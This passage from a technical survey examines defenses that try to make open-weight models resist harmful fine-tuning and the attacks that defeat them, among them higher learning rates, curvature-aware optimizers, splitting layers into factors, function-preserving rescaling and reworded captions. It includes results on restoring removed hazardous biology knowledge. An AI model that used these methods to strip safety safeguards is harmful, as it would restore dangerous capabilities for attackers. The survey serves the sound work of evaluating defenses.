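When κ is large, the right-hand side shrinks slowly. But Nguyen and colleagues observe that it is only an upper bound on the distance, so the attack may finish much sooner. In the example above, an attacker who starts at u = 1 and v = 0 with a learning rate of 0.01 reaches the minimum in one step, even though κ is 100.

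Nguyen and colleagues therefore derive a lower bound on the loss that remains after a given number of steps. The bound is a slowly shrinking share of the initial excess loss, minus a term that grows with the squared gradients along the way. To keep the remaining loss high, a defender needs a large κ and small gradients. So BECON also aims for a plateau, a region around the released weights where the harmful loss is nearly flat. Like Booster, it simulates one harmful training step, here of length ρ, and penalizes the resulting drop in harmful loss. For small ρ, this drop is about ρ times the length of the gradient, so if ρ is 0.1 and the gradient has length 0.02, the drop is about 0.002.

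The lower bound improves on the earlier justification because it limits how much progress an attacker can make, which is what a defender needs. But it applies only to gradient descent with a constant learning rate below a set limit. It also depends on the gradients throughout the attacker's training run, while BECON's penalty reduces them near the released weights. Finally, the proof assumes a loss that curves upward in every direction. Such a loss has zero gradient only at its minimum, which rules out flat points elsewhere, like (0, 0) in the toy model. Language models do not generally meet this assumption, so for them the bound provides a reason to try the method but does not guarantee that it works.

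### What the argument leaves open

An attacker with unlimited resources can reach any model from any starting point, so the important measure is the resources required by the least demanding successful procedure.

A starting point can leave an attacker with a great deal of training to do. A randomly initialized network, for example, needs a full pretraining run to become a capable model. But a defended model has to remain useful, so it keeps many of the general abilities that take so much pretraining to produce. The defender has to make harmful abilities hard to recover while leaving the rest intact.

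A defense can at most raise an attacker's cost to that of training from scratch. The limit may be much lower if an undefended model of similar ability is public, because the attacker can use that model instead. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) exclude attackers who can afford to train from scratch or distill the model, and still prove that other attackers can undo a broad class of defenses by rewriting the network.

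Below this limit, the first three premises do not rule out a defense that raises the minimum compute an attack needs. But tests of particular training runs cannot show that a defense has done so. An attack that succeeds after 50 GPU-hours shows that the minimum is at most 50 GPU-hours, while one that fails after 500 does not rule out a different attack that succeeds after 1. As Rosati and colleagues note in their work on information removal, a proof would need to limit the attacker's progress along every training path in the family. They add that a measurement taken only at release does not provide such a limit when the model's internal features change during training.

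Failed attacks can still be good evidence for a defense. If skilled people have tried many different procedures, each designed to defeat it, their failure makes it less likely that an attack that needs few resources exists. Ten runs with slightly different learning rates are much weaker evidence, because they may all fail for the same reason. Deciding how far to trust such evidence takes judgment, and an earlier line of security research gives reasons for caution.

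### The precedent of adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. An attacker might change each pixel of a picture by at most 8 out of 255 brightness levels, too little for a person to notice. The usual attack keeps the model's weights fixed and uses gradients to find pixel changes that raise the loss.

Many proposed defenses made those gradients useless. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference. None had formal proofs, but all were said to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients. Some used operations with no usable derivative, some added randomness, and others used computations so deep that the gradients vanished or exploded. Athalye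 and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

One of the broken defenses, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. At ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so an attacker can't use the gradient to decide how to change the pixel. The defense's designers tested it with an attack they had built for this encoding, and the model kept 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues ran the model with the real encoding but calculated gradients as if the encoding were smooth, which reduced accuracy to 0%.

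The designers had also trained a version against their own attack and reported 80% accuracy under that attack. The new attack cut the accuracy to 30%, below that of a model with the same kind of training but no encoding. The training had prepared the model for a weak attack. Tampering defenses that simulate an attacker face the same problem.

Athalye and colleagues attacked defenses with vanishing gradients through reparameterization, rewriting the problem in different variables so that gradients became useful again. Changing b from 0 to 1 in the toy model has a similar effect. In both cases, the solution already existed, but the original search method could not find it.

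They also list signs that a defense is only obstructing the search. Random search may succeed where gradients fail, or attacks without access to the model's gradients may do better than attacks with access. An attack may also fail even when the attacker can change the input without limit, although some change must then succeed. This last sign also applies to attacks on weights. An attacker who can change every weight can always reach a harmful model, so if an attack makes no progress however long it runs, the evaluator should suspect the attack before crediting the defense.

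In response to such results, researchers began to test defenses with adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs after studying the defense. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented thirteen more defenses, almost all of which had already faced adaptive attacks. The original evaluators had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new technical tools, and their attacks were simpler than those of the original evaluators, but no single strategy worked against all thirteen defenses. In some cases, gradient-free search worked better than gradient-based search.

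Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern in defenses meant to protect language models from malicious prompts. They bypassed twelve defenses, most more than 90% of the time, although in the original evaluations, attacks on the majority had almost never succeeded.

These results do not show that every defense fails. Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate the claims of two of the nine defenses, both of which trained the model on adversarial examples. One of the two kept 47% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues say that some of the techniques they defeated may still have merit, but that showing this would require a strong adaptive evaluation.

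### How far the precedent applies

The main similarity is that the defender commits first, and the attacker then needs only one method that works. In both settings, when a gradient search fails, the cause may be the search method more than the model.

The most important difference is that tamper resistance can only be a claim about the resources an attack requires, because an attacker with open weights can change every weight. Work on adversarial examples usually limits how far the attacker may change the input, and within that limit a model can be truly robust, sometimes provably. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that attacks on language models rarely have a comparable limit, which leaves little basis for such proofs.

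This changes what counts as success. Athalye and colleagues write that if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one, robustness has not increased. For tamper resistance, making the easiest attack take ten times as much work would be a real, if modest, gain. A critic therefore has to show both that a defense obstructs gradients and that some other procedure can get around the obstruction with little work.

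Nasr and colleagues accept that a defense can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, but they distinguish modern cryptography from a defense that can be broken in a few days on GPUs. A defense that raised the compute needed for an attack from one GPU-hour to a large fraction of that used in pretraining would be weaker than cryptography but would still exclude most attackers.

Attackers who can change the weights also have more options than attackers who can only change the input. Rando and colleagues point out that attackers with access to the weights can change both, and that the weights often have about a thousand times as many dimensions as the input. Each attack also has more settings to choose, so there are more ways to make an evaluation too weak. In this respect, tampering defenses are probably harder to test well than the record of adversarial examples suggests.

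The comparison with adversarial examples is weaker when the developer has removed knowledge from the model. An adversarial example exploits an error that the classifier already makes, so the attacker only has to find it. A model with a refusal safeguard likewise still has the blocked ability, and the attacker only has to find a way to reach it. But no search can recover facts that the model no longer contains.

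## Proofs that slowed training can be undone by rewriting the network

The scaled classifier on Pythia-160M showed that a change with no effect on a model's outputs can delay training. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues build a general defense on this kind of delay and then prove that an attacker can undo it. The defense, which they call convergence-rate control, aims to increase the number of steps training needs to converge, or settle at a low loss.

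They consider three ways to do this. A defender could place the released weights in a high-loss region that gradient descent cannot leave, but such regions are rare in deep networks, hard to find and easy to escape with some added noise. A defender could also move the weights far away from any that perform the harmful task, but pretrained weights lie close to good weights for most tasks, and attempts to increase the distance have worked poorly. The remaining option is to use the curvature of the loss.

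### Why curvature limits the learning rate

Curvature measures how fast the gradient changes as a weight moves. Take a weight u with the loss ½Lu², where L is the curvature. The gradient is Lu, so one step with learning rate η gives

new u = u − ηLu = (1 − ηL)u

A step moves the weight closer to the minimum at 0 only if 1 − ηL lies between −1 and 1, which means η must be below 2/L. At 1/L, a single step lands on the minimum. Between 1/L and 2/L, each step overshoots but ends closer than it began, and above 2/L each step ends farther away. Nguyen and colleagues prove the same limit for many weights, where L is the largest curvature in any direction.

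Plain gradient descent uses one learning rate for every weight, and the most curved direction limits how large that rate can be. This is why the less curved weight took 230 steps in the earlier example, where the curvatures were 100 and 1. If the larger curvature were 1,000,000, that weight would take about 2.3 million steps.

Rounding also limits how small a learning rate an attacker can use. A standard 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, so adding 0.00000001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. Rosati and colleagues report that many language models fail to learn when the learning rate is below about one millionth. If a defender raises the curvature far enough, every learning rate is either too large to be stable or too small to have any effect.

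The general theory is weaker than this example suggests. For gradient descent, the number of steps that guarantees a small gradient grows with L². For Nesterov's accelerated method, which has the best guarantee available to any method that uses only gradients, it grows with √L. Raising the curvature 10,000-fold multiplies the number of steps by 100 million for gradient descent and by 100 for Nesterov's method. But like the earlier bound based on condition numbers, these results give only a number of steps that is always enough, so the case for the defense depends heavily on experiments.

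### Raising the curvature without changing the outputs

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches its input in different directions. Rosati and colleagues prove that a network's largest curvature is at least some multiple of the largest singular value of a weight matrix inside it. The multiple depends on the neighboring layers and on how well their directions line up, and it can be zero. In small random three-layer networks, raising one singular value from 1 to 1,000 raised the largest curvature from about 1.5 to 580 on average.

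Their defense, spectral deformation or SpecDef, uses this link. Any weight matrix W can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ is a diagonal matrix of singular values and U and V only rotate or reflect. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values by a factor α, which turns Σ into a new matrix Σ̃. It then inserts an extra layer that cancels the change:

(UΣΣ̃⁻¹Uᵀ)(UΣ̃Vᵀ) = UΣVᵀ = W

If W has singular values 3 and 1, and SpecDef multiplies the larger one by 1,000, the deformed matrix has singular values 3,000 and 1. The inserted layer shrinks the stretched direction by a factor of 1,000 and leaves the other unchanged, so the two layers together compute the same function as the original W.

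A toy model shows the effect on training. Its output is a single weight w, which starts at 1, and the correct answer is 2. The squared loss ½(w − 2)² has curvature 1. The defender then replaces w with a product cm, where c = 0.001 and m = 1,000. The output is still 1, but a small change in c moves it 1,000 times as far as the same change in w did, so the curvature along c is 1,000², or 1,000,000.

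A learning rate of 0.1 was safe for the original model. In the rewritten one, the gradient with respect to c is (1 − 2) × 1,000 = −1,000, so the first step at that rate moves c from 0.001 to 100.001 and the output jumps to about 100,000. A learning rate of one millionth moves c to 0.002, which gives the correct output after one step. High curvature therefore slows the model's other weights, which must now use a learning rate of one millionth too, but it does not slow learning along c.

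The toy example also has obvious workarounds. An attacker can multiply c and m back together, or hold both fixed and train the other weights at the old learning rate. In their work on information removal, Rosati and colleagues observe that rewriting only the frozen weights leaves the gradients of the trainable weights unchanged. SpecDef's designers acknowledge that an attacker could combine the inserted layers with their neighbors. They did not try to disguise the layers because they had found a general attack that works against disguised versions too.

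Applying SpecDef to ten layers of gpt-oss-20b took less than 15 seconds. On the language model used in the main tests, it changed scores on standard benchmarks by at most about one percentage point, even with α at one billion.

### Tests against four optimizers

For the main tests, Rosati and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had unlearned hazardous biology through a method called ELM. They deformed five randomly chosen layers by multiplying the 25 largest singular values in each. The attacker then fine-tuned all the weights on WMDP biology questions, and the attack counted as successful if the model reached 60% accuracy. If the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, doubled first, they counted the run as diverged and the defense as successful.

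Without SpecDef, attacks with the AdamW optimizer succeeded after 26 to 120 steps on average, depending on the learning rate. With α at 10,000, every run diverged at all five learning rates, usually within about ten steps. Accuracy ended near 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. No earlier defense in the comparison withstood the full range of learning rates.

Newton's method removes the problem entirely in simple examples by taking account of curvature, but Sophia, AdaHessian and Muon all eventually failed, at different values of α. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate the curvature for each weight and take smaller steps where it is high. Muon instead makes each update about equally large in all directions of a weight matrix.

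| Optimizer | Smallest tested α at which every run diverged |
|---|---|
| Sophia | 1,000 |
| AdamW | 2,500 |
| AdaHessian | 10,000 |
| Muon | 100,000 |

Each optimizer had its own range of learning rates and values of α, so their order is only a rough guide. Rosati and colleagues say the failures occurred because these optimizers only approximate the curvature, which also changes as the weights move.

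Knowledge removal does not explain the resistance, since AdamW runs again all diverged on a Llama model without unlearning once α reached 2,500. When another unlearning method, GradDiff, had already made the model slower to retrain, an α of 1,000 was enough. SpecDef also worked on an image generator, Stable Diffusion. After attackers tried to retrain it to produce nudity, a detector found no instances of nudity in 205 images, compared with 311 for the undefended model and about 128 for an earlier defense, IMMA.

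Too small an α can help the attacker. With Muon at its highest tested learning rate, an α of 1,000 cut the average attack from 316 steps to 140, and accuracy still reached 62%. When Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on harmful questions and answers at the lowest learning rate, an α of 1,000 shortened the average run from 293 steps to 33. The harmfulness score still reached 0.67, although at least one run diverged. Here, only an α of 1,000,000 made every run diverge. Larger gradients speed up training as long as the steps remain stable, so a defender has to raise α well past this range.

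### A lock on all training

SpecDef makes no reference to harmful data. It raises the curvature for any task that trains the deformed layers, so it also obstructs someone who wants to teach the model a new language or adapt it to medical records. Obstructing training on every task was the stated purpose of an earlier version, described by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues in *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*. They present it as a global lock that makes training too slow and unstable to expect convergence on any downstream task.

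Some developers might accept a model that nobody can fine-tune. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues argue in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* that concerns about unauthorized changes may sometimes outweigh the benefits of letting users modify the weights. But allowing fine-tuning is one of the main reasons to release weights, so such a model offers much less than an ordinary open-weight model. BECON, the defense by Nguyen and colleagues, instead targets the loss on harmful data, and it largely preserved benign fine-tuning in their tests.

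SpecDef obstructs all training, which its designers list as a limitation. They suggest tying particular kinds of data to particular singular values. In July 2026, Rosati, Dadsetan and colleagues followed with *Distribution-Specific Curvature Control with Finite-Sample Guarantees for Open-Weight Safety*. As its title indicates, the paper limits curvature control to a chosen distribution, or kind of data, and offers guarantees based on a limited sample of it. Later work on information removal by Rosati and colleagues groups this method with SpecDef among interventions whose guarantees hold under specified assumptions about the attack. A narrower target would make such a defense more acceptable to ordinary users, but an attacker could still break those assumptions.

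### Where unlimited curvature has to come from

The first of two limit theorems by Rosati and colleagues concerns the means available to a defender. The curvature of a network depends on its inputs, its weight matrices and its activation functions, which are the simple nonlinear functions between layers. The theorem assumes that

- the network is feed-forward, meaning that data passes through the layers in order;
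- the inputs have a maximum size;
- the activation functions, and their first two derivatives where these exist, do not stretch distances by much.

Under these assumptions, the inputs and activation functions can contribute only limited curvature, so a defender who wants to raise the curvature without limit while keeping the outputs the same has to change the weight matrices. With some further technical conditions, the result extends to the attention, normalization and skip connections found in modern language models.

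Rosati and colleagues combine this theorem with their reasons for rejecting the other two ways to slow training, and conclude that any method that maximizes the convergence time of harmful training is vulnerable to their attack. This conclusion is broader than the theorem. The earlier toy model with output abx never leaves (0, 0) under gradient descent, although its largest curvature there is only 1. Such points may well be rare in practice, but the theorem does not rule them out. It also does not rule out a defense that slows training by a large but limited amount through some other part of the network.

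### Splitting each layer into factors

The second theorem gives the attack. Let M be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in the network, and let n be the number of layers. By inserting at most (k − 1)n extra linear layers, an attacker can reduce the largest singular value to the k-th root of M without changing the outputs. For two factors, the construction is

W = UΣVᵀ = (UΣ^½Uᵀ)(UΣ^½Vᵀ)

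The Uᵀ and U in the middle cancel, so the product is still W, but the singular values of each factor are the square roots of W's. The attacker needs only the released weights to do this and does not have to know which layers the defender changed.

In the toy model, splitting both c and m into two equal factors gives 0.0316, 0.0316, 31.6 and 31.6, whose product is still 1. The output's derivative with respect to either small factor is now 0.0316 × 1,000 = 31.6, so the curvature along it is about 1,000 instead of 1,000,000. Splitting each original weight into three equal factors reduces the curvature to 100. The largest usable learning rate rises as the curvature falls.

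Rosati and colleagues tested the attack on the Llama model with one deformed layer and a fixed learning rate. Each table cell gives the k-th root of α, which is roughly the largest multiplier left in any one factor, followed by the outcome. "Trained" means that the attack reached 60% accuracy on WMDP biology.

| Number of factors | α = 100,000 | α = 1,000,000 | α = 1,000,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
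| 1 | 100,000; diverged | 1,000,000; diverged | 1,000,000,000; diverged |
| 2 | 316; trained in 130 steps | 1,000; diverged | 31,623; diverged |
| 3 | 46; trained in 80 steps | 100; trained in 100 steps | 1,000; diverged |
| 4 | 18; trained in 30 steps | 32; trained in 30 steps | 178; trained in 30 steps |

Every attack worked when the root, which is the multiplier left in each factor, was 316 or less, and none worked when it was 1,000 or more. An undeformed layer split in the same way trained in 30 to 80 steps, so three or four factors were usually enough to restore about the original speed.

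If each factor can tolerate a multiplier of 316, the defender has to make α 316 times larger to force the attacker to add one more factor. The number of factors the attacker needs therefore grows only with the logarithm of α. The defender also cannot raise α past about 3 × 10³⁸, the largest value a 32-bit floating-point number can hold. Even if α were 10³⁸, splitting the layer into 16 factors would reduce the multiplier on each factor to about 237.

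The attacker has to enlarge the model more when the defender deforms the whole network. Rosati and colleagues did this with SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small model whose refusals normally disappear within 10 steps of harmful fine-tuning. The defender's inserted layers had increased its size from 360 million to 876 million parameters. To undo the defense, the attacker had to enlarge this defended model about fourfold when α was 100,000, sixfold when it was 1,000,000 and tenfold when it was 10,000,000. The attacker needed more factors because even moderate singular values multiply from layer to layer.

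In the tenfold case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. The whole model grew only about sixfold, from 876 million to 4.99 billion parameters, because the attack left some layers out. If an attack still took 10 steps, it would last 75 seconds instead of 27, which is no obstacle for a model of this size. For a model with 100 billion parameters, similar growth in memory and time could put the attack beyond a hobbyist's hardware, though well within a large organization's. Nobody has yet measured the growth for a fully deformed model that large.

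The theorem also proves only that this much extra size is enough, so an easier attack may exist. Rosati and colleagues consider this unlikely, because simply scaling a layer down leaves its smallest singular values too small for stable training, and clipping or rounding the weights ruins the model. SpecDef itself is easier to undo, since an attacker can merge the layers it inserts. The extra size is also temporary. The factors have no nonlinearity between them, so the attacker can multiply them together after training and recover a model of the original size.

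### Rewriting that adds no layers

Some rewritings change the course of training without adding any parameters. In their work on information removal, Rosati and colleagues derive exactly what such a rewriting does to gradient descent. Suppose an attacker replaces the weights θ with Aθ, where A is an invertible matrix that leaves the loss unchanged for every θ:

L(Aθ) = L(θ)

Differentiating both sides with respect to θ gives Aᵀ∇L(Aθ) = ∇L(θ), so the gradient at the rewritten weights is

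∇L(Aθ) = A⁻ᵀ∇L(θ)

where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of Aᵀ. The attacker now takes an ordinary step from the rewritten weights θ′ = Aθ:

new θ′ = θ′ − η∇L(θ′)

Multiplying by A⁻¹ translates this step back into the original weights:

new θ = θ − ηP∇L(θ), where P = A⁻¹A⁻ᵀ

Plain gradient descent on the rewritten model is thus the same as gradient descent on the original with every gradient multiplied by P. A matrix used this way is called a preconditioner, and it can speed up training in some directions and slow it down in others.

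In the toy model with output abx, suppose the defender leaves a at 0 and b at 0.01. The gradient with respect to a is −0.01, so a step with learning rate 1 moves a only to 0.01, and the loss hardly changes. If the attacker first multiplies a by 0.01 and divides b by 0.01, the outputs stay at zero but b becomes 1. One step with the same learning rate then moves a to 1 and the loss to zero. In this rewriting, A has 0.01 and 100 on its diagonal, so P has 10,000 and 0.0001, which speeds up learning along a by a factor of 10,000.

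Attention layers in language models allow a similar change. They compare tokens by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys, so scaling the queries up and the keys down by the same factor doesn't change the results. Rosati and colleagues tried this on BERT-Tiny, a very small language model. They trained it to 91.7% accuracy on a target task and then removed the ability from its weights, which lowered accuracy to 53.4%, close to the 50% of a randomly initialized model. In the comparison run, fine-tuning took 280 steps to restore the ability. After they rescaled the queries and keys by a factor of 32, fine-tuning took 25 steps with the same batches of data and the same choice of learning rates.

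The two versions had the same outputs and held the same information, so differences in outputs or information can't explain the difference in speed. This comparison covers a single run of a tiny model, but another measurement supports the same conclusion. A model that had never learned the target task needed only about 75 steps to learn it, while the scrubbed models needed 252 on average. Scrubbing had apparently made the weights harder to train, in addition to removing what they had learned. The model that had never learned the task was also less accurate on the material the scrubbed models were meant to retain, so the comparison is imperfect. Rescaling also changed which of two 6.9-billion-parameter models recovered faster, although one of them had never trained on the filtered-out hazardous text.

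This limits what a defender can certify from properties that rewriting leaves unchanged, such as the model's outputs. Such a certificate must hold for every rewritten version, so it cannot guarantee slower training than the fastest version allows. The guarantee can still be strong if every version trains slowly. The identity describes the whole course of plain gradient descent, but optimizers such as Adam need a separate analysis, and the attacker can use only those matrices A that the architecture allows.

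### Safety without adversaries and security against them

Rosati and colleagues distinguish two purposes for slowing training. In what they call the safety regime, the developer wants to prevent accidents, and nobody is trying to defeat the defense. For example, a user might weaken a model's refusals while fine-tuning it on harmless data, or a reinforcement learning run might reward unsafe behavior. The developer may also want to show that it acted responsibly and limit its liability. In the security regime, motivated attackers with varying skill and money study the defense and look for a way around it.

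SpecDef can serve the first purpose, preventing accidents in fine-tuning, because people who aren't trying to defeat it won't split or merge layers. But it does so mostly by preventing fine-tuning of any kind. A distribution-specific version would work better if it left harmless training alone.

For the second purpose, Rosati and colleagues rule out convergence-rate control as a source of guarantees. The extra work may deter attackers with little skill or computing power, but not a state that wants help with a weapon. They suggest looking instead at hardware that checks which software is running, encryption that permits only certain computations, and ways of compiling a model so that others cannot easily change it.

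The theorems do not cover defenses that rely on something other than slow convergence. SEAM, for example, is designed to make harmful training damage the model's other abilities, and a faster attack might only cause that damage sooner. A defense could also make each update require more computation without increasing the number of updates. Rewriting also cannot supply knowledge that a developer has kept out of the model.

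## Experiments that change the settings of fine-tuning

An attacker can change the learning rate, the order of the training data or the length of a run without knowing how a network's layers fit together, because ordinary training software offers each as an option. Rewriting the network requires some of that knowledge. Several research groups have kept using gradient training on the released weights while varying such settings, mostly one at a time.

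Researchers can more easily see why an attack succeeds if they change one setting at a time and run the same attack on the undefended model. A higher learning rate, for example, may make the attack stronger against any model. If it restores an ability as fast in the defended model as in the undefended one, the defense adds no resistance at that setting. One such run refutes a claim that the defense resists fine-tuning in general, but a failed attack supports only a claim about the settings used.

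### Repeating the original tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested RepNoise and TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. According to Zloczower and colleagues' summary, conclusions from the original evaluations did not hold when the attacks were repeated with different random seeds, or with a different trainer implementation, learning-rate schedule, prompt template or fine-tuning dataset.

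None of these changes targets a weakness of a particular defense. The random seed sets, among other things, the order of the training examples. The trainer implementation is the software that runs the training loop, and the prompt template is the fixed text that marks where a request begins and ends. People who fine-tune models often use their software's defaults for all three.

This weakens the fallback argument that such defenses at least stop people who only know how to run a standard script. If another standard script gives a different result, someone who has never heard of the defense may get past it by luck. The number of attacks in an evaluation is also a poor guide to how strong the evaluation is. TAR's designers tested 26 attackers and still missed configurations that changed the outcome.

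Later evaluators adjusted their methods. In their paper on convergence-rate control, Rosati and colleagues shuffled the data differently for each of three seeds. They also attacked only models that other researchers had trained and published, so that nobody could blame a defense's failure on a faulty reimplementation.

### Ten defenses at five learning rates

Besides testing SpecDef, Rosati and colleagues attacked ten earlier defenses at five learning rates, the highest 30 times the lowest. Nine of the defenses were altered versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and the tenth was a separate model whose developers had filtered its pretraining data.

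The attack was the same as the one on SpecDef. The attacker fine-tuned each model on 1,020 WMDP biology questions, and the evaluators tested it on 255 others. A run stopped after 510 steps, or three passes through the training questions, if it had neither passed 60% accuracy nor diverged. The table gives the average number of steps needed to pass 60%, or the accuracy after 510 steps where the runs fell short.

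| Model | Accuracy before the attack | Lowest rate | 5 times the lowest | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 48.2% | 93 steps | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 steps | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | Only 55.8% | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | Only 46.8% | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | Only 44.4% | 223 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0% | Only 30.7% | 126 | 66 | 66 |

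TAR looks almost perfect at the lowest learning rate, where 510 steps of fine-tuning raised its accuracy by less than two percentage points. At ten times that rate, about 66 steps raised it to 63.8%. The four other defenses built on Llama took 23 to 43 steps at this higher rate.

TAR slowed the attack. At ten times the lowest rate, the attack took about three times as many steps as it did on the undefended model, and at 30 times the lowest rate, nearly seven times as many. But the difference is only about 50 updates, which take very little compute on a model of this size.

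The GradDiff result at five times the lowest rate shows why a single seed can mislead. The three runs averaged 223 steps with a standard deviation of 248, which is consistent with two runs that succeeded after about 80 steps and one that used all 510. An evaluator who had run only the 510-step run would have reported that the defense worked.

The 60% target is well above the undefended model's 48.2%, so the attack did more than restore lost accuracy. Training on WMDP questions also teaches a model to answer that kind of question, and some of the training questions may give away answers to the test questions. The results therefore show that an attacker can bring a defended model up to the level of an attacked undefended one, but not how much of the knowledge was still in the weights. The training data also differs from the biology text mainly used in the TAR paper, so the learning rate alone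 does not explain the gap between that paper's average of 35.2% after attack and these results. The comparison between 30.7% and 63.8% is cleaner, because those runs used the same questions.

Refusal safeguards showed a similar pattern. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the refusal versions of RepNoise and TAR on harmful questions and answers, with a target of more than 60% of replies flagged as harmful by a classifier. At the lowest learning rate, only 9.8% of the RepNoise model's replies were flagged after about 2,600 steps. At ten times that rate, the model passed the target in 130 steps, compared with 63 for an undefended Llama model. TAR took 76 steps at the higher rate, so it hardly delayed the attack.

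### Why a larger step helps

To learn how the earlier defenses slow training, Rosati and colleagues examined the defended models' weights and gradients. The singular values of the weight matrices were close to those of the undefended model, so these defenses do not raise the curvature in the way SpecDef does. In the runs where RepNoise and GradDiff resisted the attack, the gradients became small and the loss stopped changing, which suggests that the harmful loss is nearly flat along the attacker's path. A small learning rate then gives tiny updates, but a larger one may move the weights to a region where the loss falls again.

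An optimizer that takes longer steps where the curvature is low should then help the attacker, and it did against most of the defenses. With AdamW at the lowest learning rate, RepNoise stayed below 60% for 510 steps. With AdaHessian at the same nominal rate, it passed 60% after about 65 steps. The undefended model took longer with AdaHessian (146 steps) than with AdamW (93), so AdaHessian was not simply a faster optimizer. With Sophia, the attack on RepNoise took 30 to 40 steps at each of three learning rates.

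Results varied by optimizer, although the paper concludes overall that curvature-aware methods undo earlier defenses very easily. AdaHessian never broke TAR. In every run, the model's perplexity doubled while its accuracy stayed between 25% and 28%. Muon also did poorly at its two lower learning rates, where no defended model reached 60% within 765 steps, although the undefended model mostly fell short as well. AdamW and Sophia both broke TAR, but an evaluator who had chosen AdaHessian as the one "advanced" attack would have wrongly concluded that TAR resists such attacks.

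Noisy gradients were another possible explanation. If they were the cause, averaging over more examples per update should have helped the attacker, but it made no material difference for most of the defenses.

### Changing the data, the settings and the starting weights separately

A group at Virginia Tech tested defenses for image generators, image classifiers and language models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, varied three parts of the attack separately: the data, the training settings and the parameterization from which training starts. (This is not the group that built WMDP.)

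For image generation they used Stable Diffusion v1.4, and the ability to suppress was imitating a particular artist. Two defenses received the fullest tests. IMMA trains against a simulated fine-tuning attack, and CLAMP tries to keep long fine-tuning runs from making progress. The attacker trained a small LoRA addition on 20 images. Li and colleagues then scored how closely the model's pictures matched a set of reference images, and calculated how much protection was left:

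protection = 100 × (U_undefended − U_defended) / U_undefended

U is the similarity the attacked model reaches. A result of zero means the defense makes no difference, and a negative result means the defended model learned the style better than the undefended one.

The protection score is the relative drop in similarity, averaged over three measures that can give very different results. For IMMA and Van Gogh, the undefended model scored 0.830, 0.488 and 0.629, and the defended one 0.800, 0.352 and 0.495. These are drops of 3.6%, 27.9% and 21.4%, with an average of 17.6%. IMMA therefore made the imitation only somewhat worse, even against the attack it was built for. The reference images came from the original generator and not from the artists, so the scores measure how far the generator's own version of a style returns.

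The next table averages the published results over five artists.

| Change to the attack | Protection left, IMMA | Protection left, CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 29.5% |
| Training images from a different generator | 13.3% | 21.3% |
| Captions that describe the style without naming the artist | 9.1% | 23.6% |
| Random noise in the images | 16.3% | 26.3% |
| Equally small image changes, chosen with the defended model's gradients | 12.6% | 23.5% |
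| New images, new captions and gradient-chosen changes together | 6.2% | 15.5% |
| Learning rate 3 times higher | 6.8% | 20.6% |
| Learning rate 10 times higher | 3.5% | 9.2% |
| Attention weights rescaled by a factor of 3 | 15.9% | 23.6% |
| Attention weights rescaled by a factor of 10 | 8.1% | 9.6% |

The tenfold increase in the learning rate weakened the defenses more than all the changes to the data combined. Averaged over the artists, similarity after fine-tuning rose by 0.100 for the IMMA model and 0.127 for the CLAMP model, but fell by 0.009 for the undefended model. Rosati and colleagues had found the same weakness when they tested IMMA on Van Gogh's style. Protection on the same three measures averaged about 37% at one learning rate, 4% at ten times that rate and slightly below zero at a hundred times.

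CLAMP protected one artist, Kelly McKernan, better than average. It still gave her 23.8% protection when the attacker raised the learning rate tenfold, and 31.9% when the attacker combined the three changes to the data. Raising the LoRA rank eightfold lowered her protection only from 37.2% to 29.7%.

The captions mattered because the defense depended partly on the protected artist's name. Li and colleagues measured how strongly the defender's changes amplified different words in the layers that connect text to images. The changes amplified the protected artist's name by a factor of 58 to 111, and the names of other artists by a factor of 11 to 15. A caption that describes swirling brushstrokes and thick paint instead of naming the artist avoids the word that much of the protection depends on.

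The attention rescaling is a function-preserving rewriting, so it changed only how training proceeded. Rosati and colleagues tried something similar on language models by applying a mild form of SpecDef to models that already had another defense. At a learning rate where the RepNoise model had stayed below 60% on the biology questions for 510 steps, the rewritten model passed that score after about 26. The same rewriting also sped up training of the undefended model, from 100 steps to 20, so part of the gain would help an attacker against any model. Models defended with TAR resisted better, with an average accuracy of 51% when the runs ended, and at least one run ruined the model.

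### Defenders who anticipate the change

A defender might try to close each of these gaps by adding the new attack to the simulation. This worked for TAR against one troublesome type of attack, but Li and colleagues had less success with IMMA and CLAMP.

They first rebuilt both defenses using the attacker's threefold higher learning rate. Protection at that rate averaged 6.0% for IMMA and 14.7% for CLAMP, slightly less than the original versions had achieved. The mismatch in learning rates therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Larger steps may be harder for these methods to defend against.

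They also trained IMMA on five different captions for each artist. Against the captions without names, protection averaged 8.8%, about the same as before. This is a weaker test of what an alert defender could do, because all five training captions contained the artist's name, so IMMA was never trained on the kind of caption the attacker would use.

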